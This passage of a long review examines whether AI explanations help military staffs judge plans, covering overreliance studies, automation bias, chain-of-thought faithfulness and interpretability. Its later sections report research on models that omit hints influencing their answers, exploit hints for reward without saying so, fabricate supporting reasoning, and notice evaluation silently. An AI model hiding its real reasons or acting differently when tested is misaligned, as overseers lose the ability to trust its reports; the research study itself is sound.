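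This approach suits disagreements about priorities. If one commander cares more about speed and another about casualties, a planning system could be adjusted to either. It is much less suitable for finding out whether the system has information its users lack. Every officer in the brigade prefers the northern site, so a system matched to their judgment would probably recommend it too, even if enemy artillery covered it. Matching the staff's judgment also wouldn't prove that the simulator accounted for mud.

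The program has since moved further from having a commander read an explanation and then decide. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) reports that the second phase extends the work to cybersecurity. This phase began in April 2025 and aims at "human-off-the-loop" delegation, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. Nobody approves each decision under such delegation, so explanations would mostly be useful before people hand over the task or after something has gone wrong.

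Oregon State and Charles River mostly tested students and gamers, and In the Moment tested medics. None of these studies had commanders choose among operational plans, with or without explanations. One possible question for future research, according to McVay and colleagues, is whether such systems could help decision-makers understand the trade-offs between courses of action.

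## Do explanations improve judgment or only raise acceptance?

If the planning system gave reasons for the southern crossing, the staff would probably be more willing to accept it. Whether explanations would help the brigade depends on how many of the extra recommendations the staff accepted turned out to be wrong.

### What good reliance looks like

Suppose the system recommends one of two crossing sites on 100 occasions and is right 80 times. An officer who rejects a recommendation uses the other site. Officer A sees no explanations. Officers B and C see explanations, and each accepts 90 recommendations.

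| | Officer A | Officer B | Officer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 70 | 75 | 80 |
| Wrong advice accepted (overreliance) | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Right advice rejected (underreliance) | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| **Recommendations accepted** | **80** | **90** | **90** |
| **Good decisions** | **80** | **80** | **90** |

A good decision means accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice. Suppose Officer A sees 100 recommendations without explanations and accepts 80. Officer B sees the same recommendations with explanations and accepts ten more, but five of those are wrong, so B makes no more good decisions than A. B would do equally well by accepting all 100 unread. Officer C also sees explanations and accepts ten more than A, all of them right, and so makes ten more good decisions. In both cases, a vendor could truthfully tell the army that explanations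 raised acceptance from 80 to 90 percent.

The table judges each decision by its outcome, which nobody knows in advance. Fok and Weld (2023) call this outcome-graded reliance in *In Search of Verifiability*. They prefer a strategy-graded standard, under which people should follow either their own judgment or the AI's, whichever they can expect to do better. If an officer is right 60 percent of the time and the system 99.999 percent, an unsure officer should accept the system's advice, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. By that standard, a commander could be right to cross in the south and still lose the battle. Counting outcomes is still useful in experiments, where luck tends to even out over many decisions.

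Many researchers aim for complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Officer C makes 90 good decisions with the system's help, and the system alone makes 80, so the pair achieves complementary performance if C would make fewer than 90 unaided.

### More agreement, right or wrong

Several early studies seemed to show that explanations improved decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one test on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 percent of the time, the AI 87 percent, and people with the AI's help 75 percent. Even a meaningless explanation would have raised those people's scores if it made them accept more advice.

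Bansal and colleagues used AI systems about as accurate as their participants. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions. Each group had about 100 people per task. One group saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted passages for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

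People who saw the AI's answer and confidence judged 89 percent of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 82 percent for people working alone. When they also saw highlights explaining the AI's answer, they judged 88 percent correctly. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks compared with showing only the answer and confidence.

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. In tasks using beer reviews and logic questions, explanations helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

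The logic questions are the most worrying case for a commander. One of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every answer the AI might give, including the wrong ones, in the same concise style. Among participants who saw the AI explain a second possible answer whenever it was unsure, 63 percent rated its assistance useful, compared with 45 percent of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group was no more accurate.

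Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, explaining its answer raised accuracy by 5 percent over showing its confidence. Most people could spot these mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious errors taught participants to rely on the AI less.

### Two warning measures for an unreliable agent

An alternative to explaining each decision is to warn people when the AI is likely to fail. Druce and colleagues tried this in their 18-person study of the Atari game Amidar, whose agents did badly after small changes to the board. Their display plotted two measures as the game went on. One was the value estimate error:

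VEE = Σ |Q(s_t, a) − V(s_t)|

Q is the reward the agent predicts at step t, and V is the reward it goes on to earn. The program adds up the differences from the current step to the end of the game. If two steps remain, and the agent predicts 10 and 8 but earns 6 and 5, the error is 4 + 3 = 7.

The other measure was the distance to the nearest training sample:

DNTS = min ‖F(s*) − F(s)‖²

F(s) is the list of numbers that the network's second-to-last layer produces for the current situation, and s* is any situation stored from training. The program finds the stored situation whose numbers are closest to F(s). A large distance between the two means that the network represents the current situation very differently from all the stored ones.

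Both measures would have limits at the river. The researchers couldn't calculate the value estimate error in real time because it requires playing the game to the end. The distance depends on what the network has learned to distinguish. If the brigade's policy treats marsh as road, a marsh crossing would look much like the road crossings in its training, and the display would give no warning.

The display also put the measures into words and included "what if" panels that showed how the agent would perform if, for example, the player started somewhere else. A green border meant the agent would earn more than 75 percent of its usual reward, and a red border meant less.

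Participants watched three agents in 12 video sequences and filled in questionnaires. They then looked at 36 still frames and predicted how well each agent would do. The explanations raised acceptance, but the increase in trust fell just short of significance (p = 0.058) and predictions barely improved. That p-value fits a one-tailed test, which considers only a difference in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.12.

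The group given explanations had also received about 15 minutes of training, while the others had received less than five, so the training itself may have affected their ratings.

Higher trust may not have been the right goal. One of the eight trust questions was about whether participants could judge when to trust the agent, and good warnings should raise that score. Another was about whether they were confident that the agent performed well. Because the agents were so fragile, good warnings might have lowered that score, and averaging all eight answers hides the difference. The team's later StarCraft II study, which measured how people used an AI helper, is better evidence that explanations can improve reliance.

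### Making people think before they see the answer

Perhaps the people in these studies didn't read the explanations carefully. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this idea with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time.

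Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first: they made their own choice and could revise it after seeing the AI's, clicked a button to request the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it.

| Correct ingredient identified | No AI | Immediate explanation | Designs that made people think first |
|---|---|---|---|
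| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanation immediately did far worse than people with no AI. Making people think first narrowed the gap, and they accepted the wrong ingredient 48 percent of the time instead of 64 percent.

Making people think first didn't significantly improve their overall results. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that when it was right, people who had to think first were correct about 67 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for those who saw the explanation immediately. Those who had to think first probably rejected some good advice along with the bad.

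The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short wait. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. People who enjoy difficult thinking benefited more than others.

An army could add this safeguard with little extra work by having the staff compare the crossing sites before they see the system's recommendation. The brigade's staff had already ranked the northern site first. That ranking would give them some protection if the system recommended the southern site because its data left out the mud, but it might also make them slower to accept the recommendation if enemy guns really did cover the north.

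### What hundreds of experiments add up to

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but fell 0.23 short of either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever performed better. Providing explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference.

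Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. The combination outperformed both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study in which the AI was right 73 percent of the time on two tasks. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was worse than accepting all its answers. When classifying bird pictures, they were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI.

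A possible reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to take advice about it. If so, staff would find it hard to supervise a system that was much better at planning than they were, because they would often reject its advice when it was right.

Two years later, the same researchers used AI agents to find and analyze experiments on generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. Their October 2026 results, reported in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), cover 420 papers. Much as before, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

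That is the best recent evidence in favor of explanations, but the analysis was exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. People with an AI can also outperform people alone without exercising better judgment, by accepting more advice from an AI that is better than they are.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

An explanation can reduce overreliance if it makes the AI's errors easy to see. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted a path to that exit, and the path went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

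The highlighted path reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but not in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. Checking the highlighted path is much less work than searching for the exit in a large maze, but about as much work in a small one.

Their other experiments support this account. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were accurate but tedious to follow, and people who received them overrelied about as much as people who saw no explanation. When the display turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. People may be careless with explanations partly because the stakes are low, and a commander's stakes are much higher.

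Fok and Weld argue more broadly that explanations help with a decision only to the extent that people can use them to verify the answer. They list 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where the explanation made the answer checkable, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answers and confidence were enough to produce the improvement without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations made answers checkable.

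People can't reliably match many explanations of an AI's behavior to the decisions they explain. Iyer and colleagues showed 40 people short clips of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man, along with pictures of which objects affected its decision. Half the pictures came from a different clip. People could tell whether the pictures matched the clip only 61 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 percent. An officer who can't tell whether an explanation belongs to a decision can hardly use it to find a mistake in that decision.

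Checking that a plan could work is also easier than checking that it is the best one. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where someone must find the exit with the shortest path. Highlighting a path to the recommended exit shows that it can be reached, but not that it is the closest. They predict that an explanation would help people only if it showed the shortest path to each exit. They haven't tested this, but the brigade's problem is very similar. A detailed account of the southern crossing alone wouldn't let the staff compare it with the northern one, so the system would have to show its predictions for both crossings.

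On this view, faithfulness matters less for a single decision than it seems. Suppose the system explains that enemy guns cover the northern site, and a drone finds them there. The staff now has a good reason to avoid that site, even if the policy actually chose the south because it ignores mud. They would still have to check the marsh, and faithfulness would matter the next time they used the system, because a false account of its reasoning would mislead them about when it fails.

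### Choosing between an agent's plans

The experiment closest to comparing courses of action is older than most of this research. Joseph Mercado and colleagues published it in *Human Factors* in 2016. Participants managed several kinds of unmanned vehicles in a simulation, and for each mission a software agent proposed two plans and ranked one first. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as new intelligence or the commander's intent, made the agent's first choice wrong.

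The researchers varied how much the agent's display showed. The simplest version showed the plans, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the fullest also added predicted outcomes and uncertainty. Participants made better choices when the display showed more. They also trusted the agent more, and they didn't take longer to decide or report a heavier workload.

This is encouraging because trust and performance rose together in a task that resembles military planning. A likely reason is that participants had information the agent had not taken into account, and the fuller displays helped them see where that information would change the plan. The brigade's engineers are in the same position if they know how soft the marsh is. However, the researchers had planned the agent's errors and supplied the information needed to catch them, whereas the brigade's staff may not have the information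 needed to catch an error about the enemy's artillery.

### Automation bias among the public and cadets

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automation more than its reliability justifies, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice despite good evidence for it. Both have contributed to deaths in military operations. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which three people died, partly because Patriot air-defense systems made faulty automated identifications and crews habitually left the systems on automatic settings. In 1988, the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had identified the plane correctly, but the crew rejected its output.

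Horowitz and Kahn studied 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person identified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile and could then change their answers, usually after receiving advice said to come from a human analyst or an AI. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested.

People with the least background in AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. But people can also switch because the advice is good, so switching rates alone don't show who relied on the AI too much.

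Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. This time they distinguished following right advice from following wrong advice. They estimated that in the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the survey group.

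Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may make cadets less prone to automation bias, but the experiment can't establish this. The public took the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice rounds right compared with the public's 52 percent, although the estimates adjust for this.

The researchers also report algorithm aversion in about 44 percent of trials for cadets and 45 percent for the public. These figures probably overstate how often people rejected good advice. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, which is close to the roughly 524 times that 236 cadets with five easier rounds each would have received AI advice. The count therefore seems to include cadets who identified the plane correctly at first and had nothing to change.

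Cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested, while the matched public group made almost no distinction. The cadets' response was sensible, because the description was their only information about the adviser's quality. But the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. Labelling a planning system as having passed its trials could similarly mislead officers who are planning for wet ground if the trials included none.

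None of the advisers gave reasons, so neither survey can show whether explanations would have helped. The cadets' task, identifying aircraft in seven or ten seconds, is also very different from a colonel's choice between plans.

### When would an explanation help the brigade?

These experiments suggest that an explanation helps when it lets the staff find a mistake more easily than replanning the crossing would. For the southern site, the best display might be a map of each company's predicted position every ten minutes. An engineer who saw tanks cross the marsh at road speed would recognize the error almost as quickly as the maze players recognized a path through a wall. The system should show the northern crossing in the same way, so that the staff can see where the predicted losses for the two sites differ.

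The staff could use a drone to check a prediction of artillery fire in the north, though that would take longer. A reward table that gives the southern crossing −0.14 for losses would be much less useful, because nobody could check that number before dawn. Most officers would either accept the number because it looked precise or reject it because they already preferred the north.

Staff also need to be able to check an explanation in the time available. On the night of a crossing, they probably won't read one that takes as long to verify as a wargame takes to play. If they can't check any of the reasons in time, the explanation is more likely to persuade them than to inform them. An accurate estimate of how often the system is right at similar crossings would probably help them more, since people in Bansal and colleagues' experiments did as well when they saw only the AI's confidence as when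 they also saw explanations.

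## Are a language model's written reasons its real ones?

The system that recommended the southern crossing displayed only a number. A language model given the same task would return a named operation, an order for every company and a paragraph arguing for the southern site. Earlier planners required separate tools to produce reasons for a learned choice, but a language model supplies reasons along with the plan, in the vocabulary of the staff's manuals. The paragraph may have nothing to do with how the model arrived at the plan, as Jacovi and Goldberg worried about the text generator.

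### How COA-GPT comes to give reasons

Goecks and Waytowich used a general-purpose model for COA-GPT rather than training one, and put the military knowledge into the prompt, the text a model reads before it answers. The fixed part assigns the model the role of a commander's assistant and lists forms of maneuver, such as the flank attack, and basic offensive and defensive tasks. The rest gives the mission objective, the coordinates of the bridges, and the type and position of every unit on both sides. One version of COA-GPT also takes a satellite image as input, with the forces marked on it.

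The model returns a name and an overview for the plan, and one command for each friendly unit. Each command tells the unit either to move to a point, attacking whatever it meets on the way, or to engage a particular enemy unit. The overview of one sample plan, "Operation Multiple Bridges," proposes securing several bridgeheads and then concentrating on the objective. COA-GPT draws the commands as arrows on a map, which it shows to the officer beside the overview.

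The officer revises the plan by typing instructions. In the tests, every plan that received feedback got the same two instructions. The first was for both aviation units to engage the enemy's aviation. The second was to send only the scout to one of the bridges and split the remaining ground units into two groups that would advance on the enemy artillery. Both changed what the units would do, and neither was a challenge to a reason in the overview. Once the officer approves a plan, COA-GPT simulates it and reports the score and losses.

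The prompt tells the model to explain why each plan meets four of the Army's five screening criteria, so the overview is an argument for the plan. A model that follows its instructions is unlikely to write that its plan fails. In the tests, the model had to explain how its plan differed from others even though the prompt asked for only one. It also had to call the losses acceptable before any simulation had estimated them.

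COA-GPT is still experimental. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), it was part of Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. Leaders can now draw on a shared map to show what they want. Researchers can also swap components, so the underlying model may no longer be GPT-4 Turbo, as it was in 2024. The program's manager, Amar Marathe, says that communicating intent to machines across a dispersed team is a major scientific hurdle. The announcement gives no results, and the problems it lists do not include explaining the machine's choices to the team.

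### Plausible, sound, or the actual reason

Suppose the overview for the brigade reads, "Crossing in the south avoids the enemy artillery that covers the northern approach." An officer can ask whether this reason is plausible, whether it is sound, and whether it led the model to choose the southern crossing.

A model's written reason is plausible if a competent planner might have written it. Language models learn from so much human writing that their reasons are almost always plausible, so plausibility is weak evidence that a reason is the model's real one. The law-school questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiments showed how easily someone can write a tidy argument for a wrong answer.

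The written reason is sound if the guns are there and can reach the crossing. The staff can check both with a drone and a range table, as they would if a captain had written it.

But looking at the enemy can't show whether the model picked the site for that reason. It may have picked the southern site only because it was listed first. In that case, the model would have recommended the northern site if that had been listed first, possibly with an equally sound paragraph about its firm banks and paved road, and next week it will again recommend whichever site is listed first. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose vision system registers a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the written reasoning reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believe the written reasoning will look for the wrong fault.

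The same paper requires that the reasoning steps be causally relevant and that the conclusion depend on them. COA-GPT's overview could meet this standard because it comes before the commands in the file, and each word a language model writes depends on the text so far. However, the model may already have been set to choose a particular bridge when it began the overview. Someone could test this by rewriting the overview to favor a different bridge, letting the model continue, and seeing whether the commands change. Goecks and Waytowich scored the plans on points and losses, and none of their measures covered the overview.

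### Planting a reason and looking for it

In most experiments on faithfulness, researchers introduce a possible influence on the model's answer and check whether the model mentions it. They ask a question with and without a hint that points to one answer. If the hint changes the answer, it was a cause, and a faithful explanation would mention it. Researchers usually examine the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer.

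*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the 2023 experiments by Turpin and colleagues that introduced this approach. In one version, the researchers arranged the example questions so that the correct option was always (A). The models, early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, then chose (A) more often on new questions and argued for it without mentioning the pattern. In another version, the prompt suggested an answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

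In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so an officer can't assume that a detailed rationale is a candid one. In a separate test, models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, but mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

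Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer 10,276 times. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 39.7 percent of those cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. The developer's training method affected this rate more than the model's size did.

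Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5 percent of the time) or to someone's suggestion (53.9 percent). Both kinds of hint could easily occur in a headquarters. If a staff officer types that the general likes the southern site, the model may recommend that site for that reason but mention only artillery in its explanation.

The reader may also see only a model's final answer, which is less informative than its chain of thought. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of chains of thought but only about 28.6 percent of final answers. Young concludes that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress mention of it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave most things out. In either case, an officer who reads only the overview would miss much of what the chain of thought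 contains.

These percentages are rough, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates as much as 12.9 points apart. A model that mentions a hint also isn't necessarily faithful in the rest of its reasoning. Models may leave out good information too. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. If an accurate intelligence report led the model to choose the south and the overview doesn't mention that report, nobody will know to reconsider the plan when the report goes out of date.

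### Stronger models need less written working

Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. A person multiplying two long numbers on paper uses the intermediate results, and the same can be true of a model. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports evidence that a model's answers depend more on its written steps when the problem requires more computation and when its developers have trained it for reasoning. It also describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was given an answer and made up a plausible chain of reasoning to support it. Researchers could see this by tracing the model's internal activity, but not by reading the text. Choosing between two crossing sites may be easy enough for a model to do before it writes anything, so even a long justification may not show how it chose.

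As models improve, more problems become easy in this sense. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a study from OpenAI, measured how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how far they can control what they write when they do reason in writing. Both abilities tend to grow with the changes developers make to improve their models, and the researchers expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic has found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. So replacing the old model inside COA-GPT with a current one would probably give the staff better plans but make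 the accompanying paragraph a weaker guide to how the model chose them.

### Deleting one sentence from the prompt

A staff can learn much about a model's real reasons by changing the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this method in *Would this change your answer?* Their program looks for unexpected behavior in a model's responses, lists possible causes, edits the prompt to test them and runs it again many times. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code would produce in 26 of 30 responses. The names of the code's two inputs, "max" and "min", had caused the mistake, which appeared in only one of 30 responses after the program renamed them "a" and "b". A complete investigation cost about one or two dollars.

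The brigade could do the same. Suppose the model picks the southern site in 27 of 30 runs. It still does so in 25 runs without the artillery report in the prompt, but in only 6 without the remark about the general's preference. The argument about artillery may be sound, but the recommendation depended mainly on the general's preference.

The method only tests causes that somebody thinks of, and deleting a sentence may change more than one thing. Sometimes there is no useful cause to find. Karvonen and colleagues excluded behavior that shifted for no apparent reason when they made minor wording changes. If the choice of crossing site were that unstable, the staff would have a stronger reason for doubt than any flaw in the overview.

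They also trained models on the results of these experiments. The models became better at predicting whether a given edit would change their own answers, even for kinds of prompts they hadn't trained on. Training them to explain their behavior in open-ended text, which is what a commander would ask for, had mixed results.

Another approach makes part of the reasoning faithful by design. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates a question into computer code and the code produces the answer. A planning system could have the model fill in a decision matrix and let an ordinary program add up the scores, so that the matrix would be the real reason for the ranking. The model's estimates of casualties and hours would still need checking, and much of an operation is hard to express in code.

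### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers would ideally compare the written reasons with what happens inside the network. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe a snapshot of another model's internal activity in words, and a second to reconstruct the snapshot from the description. A better reconstruction means that the description must carry more information about the snapshot. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions indicated that the model sometimes registered that it was being evaluated without mentioning this in its text, and other methods supported the finding. An army that tests its planning model only in exercises would want to know whether the model registers that it is being tested.

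But the training rewards a good reconstruction and does not require the description to be true. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI three tools for reading internal activity, including this one, and had it predict whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behavior. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. Their output usually mentioned both the cause and the behavior but almost never connected them. For the brigade, such a tool might report "artillery" and "southern site" without showing that one led to the other.

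A newer method, described in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026), trains a model to write passages that strongly produce a given pattern of activity in the original model. Anyone can check a passage by running the original model on it, which avoids part of the problem. The check confirms what the pattern responds to, but not what it contributed to a decision.

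In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to understand networks completely, now gives priority to work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic uses such tools to monitor deployed models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and colleagues had reported a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier. Some researchers are more hopeful. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most individual neurons are now understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and even if he is right, the staff would still have to work out how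 a great many neurons combined to favor one riverbank.

Armies may not be able to check a model's written reasons by inspecting its network. The 2024 version of COA-GPT sent its prompts to OpenAI and got text back. A staff using such a system can edit the prompts but can't inspect the network.

### Officers also make up reasons afterwards

One reply is that people also misreport their reasons. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the one on the far right. None gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Turpin and colleagues found something very similar with option (A). The colonel who chooses the northern site at a glance may be no better than a model at reporting what led to the choice.

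Comparing a model to a colonel is fair when the question is whether an argument is sound, because a staff can test either one's argument about artillery in the same way. The comparison is weaker when the staff has to rely on the same source again. If the colonel says he chose a plan because of the guns in the north and a patrol finds them gone, the staff will expect him to reconsider. He remembers what he said and has to keep working with the people who heard it. A model's next plan has no connection to its last overview unless somebody puts that overview in the prompt. The same model used in ten headquarters could also repeat the same hidden preference in all of them, whereas ten colonels would have different quirks.

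The model is easier to examine in one respect, though. Nobody can usefully show the colonel the same map 30 times with one sentence missing, because he would remember the first time. The brigade could run this test on the model in a few minutes, while the drone was still on its way to look for the guns.

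## How did chess and Go experts receive strong moves that came without reasons?

Chess and Go players have been judging strong, unexplained machine moves since the 1990s, often in public. In May 1997, world chess champion Garry Kasparov played six games in New York against Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer. He had beaten an earlier version the year before.

### Two moves that Kasparov misread

Kasparov won the first game. Near the end, when Deep Blue was already losing, it moved a rook for no purpose that he could see. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver reports that Kasparov and his team studied the position that night. They concluded that the machine must have rejected the more natural move because that move led to checkmate twenty or more moves later. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told Silver that the cause was a software fault. The program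 had failed to choose a move and picked one at random as a last resort.

In the second game, Deep Blue could have won two pawns with its queen. Programs of that period tended to grab material, so Kasparov expected it to take the pawns. Instead it made a quiet exchange and then a bishop move that ended his hopes of a counterattack. These moves seemed so human that he suspected a grandmaster had helped the machine, and he asked for records of its calculations. IBM published them only after the match.

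Kasparov then resigned, probably too early. Deep Blue had misplaced its king near the end, and analysts soon found a defense that they thought would have used the mistake to draw. Kasparov may have missed it because he assumed that a machine playing so well would not have left him a draw. The next three games were draws, and he lost the last in 19 moves, which gave Deep Blue the match by 3½ to 2½.

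Silver suggests that the rook move affected how Kasparov approached the second game, which is plausible but hard to prove. Kasparov did not know the reason for the machine's rook move, so he came up with one that gave the machine far too much credit. A staff that respects its planning system could make the same mistake about the southern crossing.

### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround the most territory. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions in strong players' games, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016, it played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles.

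On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a black stone in a mostly empty area on the right side of the board. Observers first took the move for a mistake, according to MIT Technology Review's interview with David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher. Some thought it must be a glitch, according to Quartz's *It's not a human move*. Lee spent more than 12 minutes on his reply. Dean's *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026) recounts that the engineers looked into the program and estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played the move.

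After AlphaGo won the game, opinion of the move quickly improved. Lee said he had thought of the program as a calculator of probabilities, but this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Google DeepMind now credits the move with overturning centuries of traditional wisdom, which may be too generous. An Younggil, a professional player who reviewed the game, called the move rare and intriguing, but he also praised Lee's reply and thought control of the game changed hands several times afterwards. The game lasted 211 moves, so the win doesn't show how much this one contributed.

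Fan Hui, the European champion, also found the move odd at first but soon called it beautiful, according to a *Wired* report excerpted in The Loop's *The sadness and beauty of watching Google’s AI play Go* (2016). He had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October and, according to blay.se's *some questions after move 37* (2016), had since spent months playing against it to help prepare it for Lee. In those months, his world ranking rose from 633 to about 300. He may have changed his mind quickly because he had seen far more of AlphaGo's play than most people watching, but his work with DeepMind meant he wasn't a neutral observer.

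The same blog post compares AlphaGo's move with the one that made Kasparov suspicious. Nobody could reasonably accuse a grandmaster of secretly supplying AlphaGo's move, because no grandmaster understood it.

Some of AlphaGo's other moves looked lazy rather than strange, many of them because the program maximizes its chance of winning, not its margin. It would choose a 99 percent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 percent chance of winning by 20 points. Commentators who knew this could see why it gave up points when it was ahead, without needing a separate explanation for each move. A commander would get similar help from knowing how the planning system's reward trades casualties against time.

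### The game AlphaGo lost

An essay on the Future of Life Institute's website compares people who think they can spot AlphaGo's mistakes to people who think they can see exploitable patterns in stock prices. It argues that we should start with a very strong suspicion that they are wrong, even if their arguments look reasonable. This is good advice on average, since AlphaGo was the better player, but it would have misled anyone who followed it in game four.

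Lee's 78th move in that game was a surprise attack in the center. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, said afterwards that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply, move 79. AlphaGo still estimated its chance of winning at about 70 percent then, and the estimate didn't collapse until around move 87. It resigned after 180 moves. Anyone watching the estimate would have had no warning for several moves. The brigade's 74 percent could be just as slow to reflect a problem, and a crossing leaves less opportunity to recover than a game of Go does.

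According to Google, Lee's move 78 also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. The figure predicts what people do, so it measures how unusual a move is, not how good, and a terrible move could easily have the same figure. Similarly, the recommendation is surprising because every officer ranked the southern site second, but that doesn't make it more likely to be excellent than wrong.

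### What professional players learned

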